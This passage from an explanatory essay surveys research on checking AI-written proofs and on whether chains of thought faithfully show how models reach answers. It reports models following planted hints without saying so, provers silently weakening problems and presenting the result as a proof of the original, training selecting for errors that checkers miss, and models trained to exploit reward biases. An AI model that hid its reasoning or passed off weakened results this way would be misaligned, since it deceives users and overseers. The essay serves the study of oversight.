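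Models have improved greatly since then. Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model that solves 91% of a standard set of 500 problems from the same collection, without choosing among attempts. Most training of this kind now rewards final answers, because comparing an answer with a key is easy. Such training can still reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, which is the problem Uesato and colleagues had worked on. When Wang and colleagues collected several models' answers to 2,500 questions in science, engineering and mathematics, human annotators found that 16.98% of the answers were right but had a flawed derivation.

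Wang and colleagues tested AI checkers on 2,530 solutions labelled by eighteen experts. They kept only solutions on which GPT‑OSS‑120B gave mixed verdicts over eight attempts. The best models' verdicts matched the experts' about 88% of the time. A separate comparison tested eight weaker checkers only on solutions with right answers but flawed derivations. CompassVerifier, a specialised grader, caught 4.66% of these, and GPT‑OSS‑120B caught 45.92%.

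In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving models the right answer made little or no difference to how well they identified wrong steps. They tested four models on three types of flaw. The difference was not significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons and was negligible in the twelfth. Knowing the right answer can show a checker that a wrong answer involved an error somewhere, but not which step contains it.

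Process grading also needs a rule for steps that the author later abandons. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 reasoning texts by five models. They found that when models were trained to reason at length, most of the wrong steps in their texts played no part in deriving the final answer. The models often corrected a mistake within a few lines. A grader that failed every text with a wrong step would therefore reject many good derivations. It makes more sense to grade the finished argument without the discarded attempts, though that argument may not show how the model reached its answer.

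### Checking research-level proofs step by step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses 21 AI-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. An AI agent checks each proof by splitting it into steps and trying to write out each one in more detail. For every step, it must list what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside literature and what is trivial background. A step passes only if the longer version works and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To call a step flawed, the agent must identify a specific error, such as a false statement, and then recheck that error. If it makes no progress in five consecutive rounds, it rejects the proof.

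Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods and ran each three times. The last column below shows the opening calculation applied to his results, with half of the proofs assumed to be sound and every missed error counted as a pass.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Chance that a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.4 judging the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 76% |
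| Codex 5.4 judging the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 77% |
| Codex 5.4 judging one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 89% |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 100% |

The 100% comes from only ten invalid proofs. A checker that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 5% of the time, and a pass from it would mean only a 74% chance that the proof is valid. The agent and reading one sentence at a time both judge 18 of 21 proofs correctly, but they make different mistakes. Catching every invalid proof is more useful to someone who wants to rely on a pass.

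All three of the agent's errors on valid proofs involved unstated conventions. In one problem, the proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix whose stated properties allow zeros there. Experts accepted this because the entries are normally positive in that field. The agent was arguably right that the text lacked a premise, but a checker that doesn't know a field's conventions will reject good work in it.

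The proofs and the experts' comments on them were public, so they might have been in a model's training data. Sun threw out any run with a mention of the source material in its log. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a one-line request to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, got all 21 right, which was better than Sun's agent did. Sun suspected that it had learned from the published discussions. If so, the same could be true to some extent of the other models.

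### Missing steps

A checker can read every line of an argument without noticing that a step is missing. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to grade-school problems and asked four small models whether the answer followed. They passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The model that passed 99% hardly checked anything, since it replied with just the word "valid" for 148 of 150 solutions. The largest model was more selective, objecting to 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

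As Madiraju points out, some of these passes aren't mistakes. If a solution goes from "3 boxes of 12 eggs" to "so 30 are left after 6 break", a reader can supply the missing 36, and the answer follows. His figures show that the models rarely react to a gap, but they don't measure how often the models would accept a gap that no true claim could fill.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) gives a more serious example from graph theory. A plane graph is a drawing of dots joined by lines that don't cross, and its dual has a dot for each region of the drawing. The usual correspondence between a graph and its dual requires the graph to be connected. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that left out this assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing assumption. GPT‑5.2 Pro noticed that it was missing.

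Models seem to find errors better when someone asks them specifically about completeness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first had GPT‑OSS‑120B compare each solution's final answer with the known one, then asked it whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On 200 solutions, the combined verdict was right 93.5% of the time, judged against GPT‑5.4 with people settling disagreements. But comparing final answers had already removed many bad solutions, and a new result has no known answer to compare against.

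### Sound calculations from impossible premises

A checker that finds every invalid or missing step can still approve a useless argument if it doesn't question the premises. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a consistent problem and a version in which they had changed a value or an assumption to make the situation impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

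In one pair of problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. With the given loads, the beam's left end rises by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT‑6 Astra replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the gauge contradicted the calculation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction, but ignored the gauge, calculated the answer for a beam whose end rises, and reported the problem as solved. Sonnet 5, an older Anthropic model, took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

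Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject a combined 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 of them answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". A program that reads only the status will miss the correction, which an engineer reading the reply will see. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose and not in the structured part of the answer that software would use. AI raters labelled the replies, and eight of the 12 cases involved the beam, so the proportions may not hold for other problems. An older model, Opus 4.8, failed to reject 23 of 30 flawed problems. It stated the flaw in only eight of those 23 replies, and five of those eight still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

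Checking the steps wouldn't catch either kind of failure. In the corrected version, the calculation describes a different beam from the one in the question, even if every step is correct. In the uncorrected version, the premises contradict one another, and in standard logic any conclusion follows validly from contradictory premises. A checker therefore has to compare the premises with one another and with the original problem before looking at the steps.

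Being good at solving problems also doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when one has no solution. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems but rejected seven of the 30 flawed ones, whereas GPT‑5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

Yang and Wang then retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 under the old format in the same round of tests. Opus 4.8 went from nine to 30. But three of the four models solved fewer of the consistent problems under the new format, with Opus 4.8 falling from 24 to 19. The 12 for Opus 5 is odd, because the model had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company had changed the model or its results vary that much, but in either case an error rate measured on one day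 may be wrong on the next.

Other changes to a prompt can make a model perform worse. When Madiraju told a small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

### How often experts disagree

Most of these experiments treat experts' verdicts as the truth, but experts disagree about AI-written proofs fairly often. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded AI-written answers to 43 research-level questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. On a scale from 0 to 3, the two graders gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons and differed by at most one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the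 proof contained incorrect logic. Some graders marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed.

Graders' error rate can be roughly estimated from how often they agree. If two graders are each wrong with probability e, independently, the probability that they are both right or both wrong is (1 − e)² + e². For an agreement of 66.7%, e is about 21%. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of about 90% for competitions where graders mark solutions only as right or wrong, which would make e about 5%. The true rates could be higher if graders tend to miss the same errors, or lower because some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as incorrect logic.

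Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. On another 50 solutions, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors, they agreed exactly on 51% and never differed by more than a point. Graders also disagree about students' work. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports exact agreement on about 45% of 171 quiz answers, and *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports it on 32.3% of 65 homework answers. Two people who give a proof 6 and 7 points may still agree on whether it works, so the yes-or-no questions are more informative here.

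Graders may feel sure of a verdict even when another grader would disagree. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges who marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect could flag a verdict as uncertain, but did so for less than 3% of the proofs. A better safeguard is to have two people grade the same proof and discuss any difference. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts graded more than 40% of the solutions twice and flagged any pair of grades more than one point apart.

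Averages can make a grader look more reliable than it is on a single proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 with experts' averages on two sets of problems. A grader that is too generous to one proof and too harsh on the next can still rank the models correctly. The paper recommends that people keep checking individual grades.

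### When the checker resembles the author

A false acceptance rate measured on one author's errors may not apply to another's. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. At first they used the same model for both jobs, in separate calls so that the checker couldn't see the prover's working. The model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, which they attribute to the checker sharing the prover's habits of reasoning.

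Other experiments also found that models are worse at catching their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, accounting for how readily each model accepts errors in general and how hard its own errors are to spot. All six were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own mathematics than in that of the other models tested. All three checkers in that comparison found it easier to catch errors by the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4. Checkers may therefore accept a larger share of errors as the models they check improve, even though those models make fewer errors.

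A checker can be much less reliable when it shares false beliefs with the model whose arguments it checks. Suppose it accepts 10% of unsound arguments from models outside its own family. For a model in the same family, 30% of unsound arguments rest on false beliefs that the checker shares. If the checker accepts all of these and 10% of the rest, its false acceptance rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If half of all arguments are sound and the checker accepts 95% of those, the probability that an accepted argument is sound falls from 90% to 72%. Testing the checker only on arguments from other families would not reveal this drop.

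*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares 12 models from four families and finds that, as checkers, they accept too many wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family. Checkers from a different family improved the results more, and they helped most when their own solutions differed most from those of the model being checked.

A model can nevertheless check its own work well under the right conditions. In An and colleagues' finished system, the checker sees only the problem and the final proof. It first compares the problem statement word by word and checks the citations and structure, then looks at the individual steps. With GPT‑5.5 as both prover and checker, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. That is impressive for research problems, but with only 17 cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high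 as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

### Selecting the errors that checkers miss

Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever a checker passes its arguments. Suppose the model starts out making ten kinds of error equally often, and the checker catches nine of them. Training discourages those nine, because arguments containing them earn no reward, but not the tenth. Eventually most of the remaining unsound arguments contain the tenth kind, so the false acceptance rate rises, even though the checker hasn't changed and the model may not have tried to deceive anyone.

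If training raises the share of unsound arguments that the checker passes from 10%, as in the opening example, to 60%, the checker passes 300 of the 500 unsound arguments along with the 475 sound ones. About 61% of the arguments it passes are then sound. Training may also make more of the arguments sound, which would partly offset this, but about 86% of them would have to be sound for a pass to be as reliable as before.

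The 60% figure is an illustration, but selection can produce rates that high. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT‑OSS‑120B accepted 54% of the incorrect solutions, partly because the test included only solutions on which that model was inconsistent. Training against a checker would also select for such cases, even if nobody intended it.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT‑OSS‑120B to train other models, rewarding a solution only if both its answer and its derivation passed. The larger model averaged 47.1% on seven tests when trained this way, compared with 43.2% when only the answer was rewarded, though on one of the tests it scored 31.6% rather than 41.3%. Even an unreliable step checker can therefore be useful in training. But these tests grade final answers, so they don't measure how many of the trained model's derivations are sound or how often the checker now accepts a bad one. Experts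 would have to examine a new sample of the derivations it accepts after training to find out.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect without any training. If a checker accepts 10% of unsound proofs and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that it will accept at least one of ten flawed proofs. An and colleagues' prover receives the checker's reports before trying again, so it can also adapt to the checker's objections. The researchers found that models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original. Every step of such a proof may be valid, so a checker can find the change only by comparing the proof with the original problem.

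### Better grading of the same proof

Running the same checker several times and taking the most common verdict helps only a little. Ospanov and colleagues measured how well models' grades matched the experts' on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large differences between grades lower the score more than small ones. The two experts scored 0.76 with each other. Taking the most common of 16 grades instead of a single grade raised the models' agreement scores by about 5% on average, but no model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

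Their own method has the model write a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates these justifications over many rounds, returning most often to the grades that have done well or that it has rated only a few times. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.63, but left DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash at 0.66. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also got better at checking another model's.

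Ospanov and colleagues' method requires a reference solution, which nobody has for a theorem being proved for the first time. Without one, the best of their models scored 0.53 using the ordinary methods.

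## Does it matter whether the written reasoning is how the AI reached its conclusion?

A grader reads a model's proof as an argument. The proof can also be read as a record of how the model got its answer, and that record can be false even when the argument is good. For example, dividing 131 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 leaves a remainder each time, which shows that 131 is prime even if the model got its answer from a list of primes in its training data. Mathematicians' proofs are often poor records too, since people may guess a result first and look for a proof afterwards.

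If an argument is complete and the reader has checked every step, it doesn't matter whether the AI used that argument to reach its conclusion. It does matter when the reader takes something on trust, such as a premise, a judgement about how to weigh the evidence, or a claim to have searched thoroughly.

Suppose an AI system recommends a blood thinner for a 78-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The drug lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of bleeding, and the patient has had a bleeding ulcer. The system writes that the patient's kidneys work normally, that the risk of a stroke outweighs the risk of another bleed, and that it found no trial suggesting otherwise. The doctor can look up the kidney test, but she can't check the weighing of the risks in the same way because the text gives only the result. She also can't tell from the text whether the system searched for trials at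 all.

Suppose the referral letter mentions that a senior cardiologist favours the drug, and the system recommended it only because of that remark. Its sentence about strokes and bleeding would be just as convincing, even though the system hadn't weighed one against the other. The doctor might also count the cardiologist's opinion twice. Say the cardiologist and the system each choose the better of two equally promising options 80% of the time. If they judge independently and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the system copied the cardiologist, the probability is 80%.

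Researchers often take the written reasoning to be a true record of how the AI reached its conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by giving a model the same question twice, once with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

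In an influential early study from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. The feature affected the final answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. This ruled out the simplest picture, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used planted hints to test models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek‑R1. They found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

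Some of the switches in such a test happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of questions when it is asked them again, and moves equally often to each of the three other options. It will switch to the hinted option on 3% of questions even if the hint has no influence. If it switches to that option on 18% of questions when the hint is present, a sixth of those switches are due to chance, and in those cases a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing.

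The test also needs models that follow hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends the method, but quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. In the experiments of *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases. Earlier work had counted all these cases as faithful, even though many models didn't mention the hint. These cases are hard to classify because a hint that had no influence arguably doesn't belong in an account of how the model reached its answer.

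*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that calling a chain of thought unfaithful for not mentioning a hint assumes a network's computation could be written out as a neat series of steps. Any readable account has to leave out almost all of the arithmetic, which is a good reason not to demand completeness but doesn't excuse every omission. If the system would have recommended something else without the cardiologist's remark, the doctor needed to know about that remark more than anything in the text.

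### What the visible answer leaves out

Users may see only the short answer that follows a model's reasoning. Young compared the reasoning with the answers in 12 models whose weights are public. He gave them 498 questions with six types of misleading hint and collected the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched the reasoning and the answer in each case for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

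| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Working only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. The words appeared only in the working in 94.7% of cases for Step‑3.5‑Flash, but in 19.6% for Qwen3.5‑27B. GPT‑OSS‑120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned it in its answer. The results also varied by type of hint. The words appeared in both the working and the answer in 58.8% of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, but only in the working in 72.2% of cases where the hint was an earlier answer that the model was supposed to stay consistent with.

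Word searches are a crude measure, as Young acknowledges. His lists include "pattern" and "source", which a model might use in a question about genetics or history without referring to the hint. The written reasoning is also far longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a listed word. And the 10,506 cases may include some in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Young reports in a companion study that changing how the texts are classified can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The individual percentages are therefore unreliable, but an answer-only share of 0.5% is so small that the direction of the difference is probably real. A doctor who reads only the explanation in the answer may well miss the cardiologist's influence.

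### Cutting or changing the text

Researchers can also test faithfulness by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. Young notes that models could still reach correct answers after such disruption. For the argument that 131 is prime, a researcher might stop the text after the division by 5 or change it to say that 7 divides 131. If the model still answers "prime", it may not have needed the divisions.

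The model may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down. If the answer does change, that shows the text affects the answer, but not that the meaning of the text does. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the words mean.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches each test to a different way that reasoning can be unfaithful. Planted hints can reveal post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model writes a plausible justification for an answer it had already chosen. Cutting or altering the text can reveal scaffolding, in which the model needs the computation that goes with the words but the words don't describe it. Paraphrasing can reveal hidden content, because a model that relies on the exact wording should do worse when the wording changes but the apparent meaning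 doesn't. A model can pass one test and fail another, so Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests instead of one score.

### Reading the answer before it is written

A network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text, sometimes contain the final answer long before the text does. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's answer from an unfinished chain of thought. A probe, a small program trained on the activations, predicted the answer from them alone. Forced answering cut the text off and made the model choose an answer immediately. A text monitor, another language model, read the text so far and identified which option, if any, it had reached.

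DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the text monitor needed much more of the written reasoning to do so. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the reasoning progressed.

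Boppana and colleagues measured this by how fast each method's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference near zero between the probe's rate and the text monitor's rate means that the activations and the words approached the answer at about the same pace. For DeepSeek‑R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT‑OSS‑120B, the contrast between the two sets of questions was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

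One recall question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek‑R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The text followed the computation more closely on a question about the programming language Python. At first, the probe predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38, the text turned to how Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed too.

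Remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider" were also less common in texts where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, which suggests they were not just for show. In those texts, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the other texts. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when such a remark appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

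A model that settles on an answer early may go on to check it rather than only pretend to reason. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and still go through the alternatives, and that check is useful even if it nearly always confirms the first impression. To test whether the remaining text was useful, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek‑R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%. On the recall questions, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the text was therefore unnecessary for most answers, though the small loss of accuracy suggests that it sometimes corrected a wrong one.

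### Informative without being faithful

A reader may be able to learn what a model did even from a false account of it. Suppose a model can't solve a maths problem but has the clue "answer is 7 + 8 × 2". It writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then asks what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, but any reader can see that the model didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B for its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It gave each model maths problems that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers instead of a choice among four options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that a model could work out only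 in writing.

METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that required written working and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often failed to mention very simple clues, which they could use without writing anything down. Even so, a detector given the problem and the model's text, but not the clue, identified 99% of the attempts that used the simplest clues.

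Monitorability is the ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and here it was high even where faithfulness was low. Across all clues, the detector caught 99.3% of the attempts that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. These rates are less reassuring when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of 10,000 attempts used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one in five flagged attempts would have used a clue.

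METR also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. The finding depends on tasks being hard enough to require written reasoning, and fewer tasks are that hard as models improve. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI, which describes the range of tasks GPT‑6 Astra can do without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

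For the medical recommendation, high monitorability would help the doctor notice that the system had relied on the cardiologist. But METR's detector only had to detect whether a model had used a clue. Judging whether the system had weighed the risks well would be a different task, and the detector's 99% doesn't measure performance on it.

### Evidence for one is not evidence for the other

Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers need to test faithfulness and monitorability separately. A monitor can fail to understand a faithful text, and it can succeed without using the text at all.

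In their first study, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek‑14B look for security holes in 200 pieces of code. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a weakness. A program given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the text the model had just read. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that one probe relied on. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed parts chosen at random. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the steps described in the text influenced the verdict.

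A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their verdict matched the human one 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have matched 53%. In one case, a program measured a text's length and set aside room for two copies. DeepSeek‑14B wrote that a null character inside the text would make the program underestimate the space. All three jurors accepted this, but the copies fit because the measuring and copying functions both stop at the first null character.

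Li and colleagues also gave DeepSeek‑14B 398 multiple-choice questions with and without an expert's endorsement of a wrong option. On one question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages until a "Stanford professor" endorsed trade routes. A monitor distinguished changed from unchanged answers in all 22 cases it received, but it also had the correct answers, and comparing them with the model's answers would have worked equally well. Seven attempts to trace the effect to a small part of the network failed. About 73% of the selected texts mentioned the expert, though a mention doesn't show how the endorsement affected the answer.

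Neither study settles how faithful DeepSeek‑14B's reasoning is, and Li and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They focus on what people can conclude from each result, and propose that anyone reporting on a chain of thought should say which links between computation, text, answer and monitor they have tested and which they have assumed. A university could then use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a claim of authority, at least in similar cases, but it could not present the written reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

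Li and colleagues' monitor used the correct answer to achieve its perfect score, but someone who already has that answer doesn't need the reasoning to check a conclusion. When nobody can check a conclusion directly, the monitor would have to work from the text, and the score doesn't show that it could do so.

### What developers report

Users of commercial models usually have to rely on the developer for evidence of this kind, because they see a summary of the working or none of it. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026. They looked for five things:

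- access for qualified outsiders to the full chain of thought and the relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can read the chain of thought;
- scores on tests of faithfulness;
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

They rated all three companies' disclosure as full on the last item and partial on the other four. A partial rating can cover anything from results on a single subject to a separate research paper. None of the companies published a full set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind didn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports. The companies also define and measure these properties differently, so the figures don't show whose models are more faithful. Most of the figures come from tests that outsiders can't repeat without access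 to the models' full reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability declined from GPT‑5.6 Sol to GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

Disclosures like these help people decide how much to rely on chains of thought in general, but the doctor can't use them to determine whether the paragraph she is reading describes how the system reached this recommendation. A model whose written reasoning is faithful 95% of the time overall might be much less faithful when a letter contains a senior colleague's opinion.

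### Can anyone settle the matter by looking inside?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, presents the Jacobian lens, a method for reading some of what a model computes but doesn't write down. The activations at a model's last layer determine which token it writes next. The lens estimates how a small change at an earlier layer would affect the last layer, on average across contexts. For example, if raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score for the word "orange" by 0.2 in one context and by 0.4 in another, the effects are 2 and 4 per unit, and the average is 3.

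Gurnee and colleagues average such effects over 1,000 prompts. If h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h′ for those at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later, they calculate

J = average of ∂h′/∂h.

They multiply the activations by J and apply the model's final step, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that these activations would, on average, make the model likely to write at some point. Averaging over many contexts picks out ideas that the model could put into words, whether or not it does so in this context.

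In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. The model wrote only the sentence, so anyone who read the text as a complete record of the model's computation would have been wrong.

One way to test the lens is to change what it has found and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. This is a better test than whether the lens produces a plausible list of words, because people easily find meaning in such lists. When Claude was asked to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude named it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "soccer" component of the activations with a "rugby" one, leaving the rest unchanged, and Claude answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the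 new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The test also needs a control, since changing any large part of the activations might have had the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. When they held the readable part fixed, swapping the remainder had no effect. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still conversed normally when researchers suppressed everything the lens can read, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

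Another way to test the lens is to use it on models whose hidden tendencies are already known. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score models' answers, and found the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". Two models are a small sample, but researchers can check the lens's results against these known tendencies, which they can't do with an ordinary model.

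Finding a word with the lens is better evidence than failing to find it. The basic version can read only concepts that correspond to a single token, its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. In another experiment, Claude had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It used the right tense, so the tense had influenced its answer, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about when the events took place. Similarly, the cardiologist's opinion could decide a recommendation even if the lens never showed "cardiologist".

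Suppose a better tool showed beyond doubt that the risks of stroke and bleeding both affected the medical system's recommendation and that the cardiologist's remark didn't. The doctor could then treat the recommendation as a second opinion. She still wouldn't know whether the system gives the two risks the right weight, because that depends on what happens to patients who take the drug.

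## Can a good track record replace a check of the reasoning?

A doctor who can't tell how a medical system reached its recommendation can still ask how often its earlier recommendations were right. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known account of why that might be enough. According to his process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, so people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing any optics.

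Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is weak evidence about the next. They apply this idea to computer simulations in an account called computational reliabilism, which holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Durán later extended the account to machine learning.

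A track record is evidence of reliability, but it isn't the same thing. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. An app that forecast "no snow" in London every day from May to September would have an excellent record but no tendency to be right in January.

### Evidence of reliability

Goldman's theory requires only that the process is reliable, whether or not the believer has evidence of this. That doesn't help the doctor, who has to decide whether to believe this particular system. Durán and Formanek therefore ask researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to test a simulation. They list four sources of evidence:

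- verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share;
- the history of similar methods that have worked or failed;
- expert knowledge.

As an example of robustness analysis, they describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. Their agreement therefore supports the predicted timing of the peak better than the predicted size of the epidemic.

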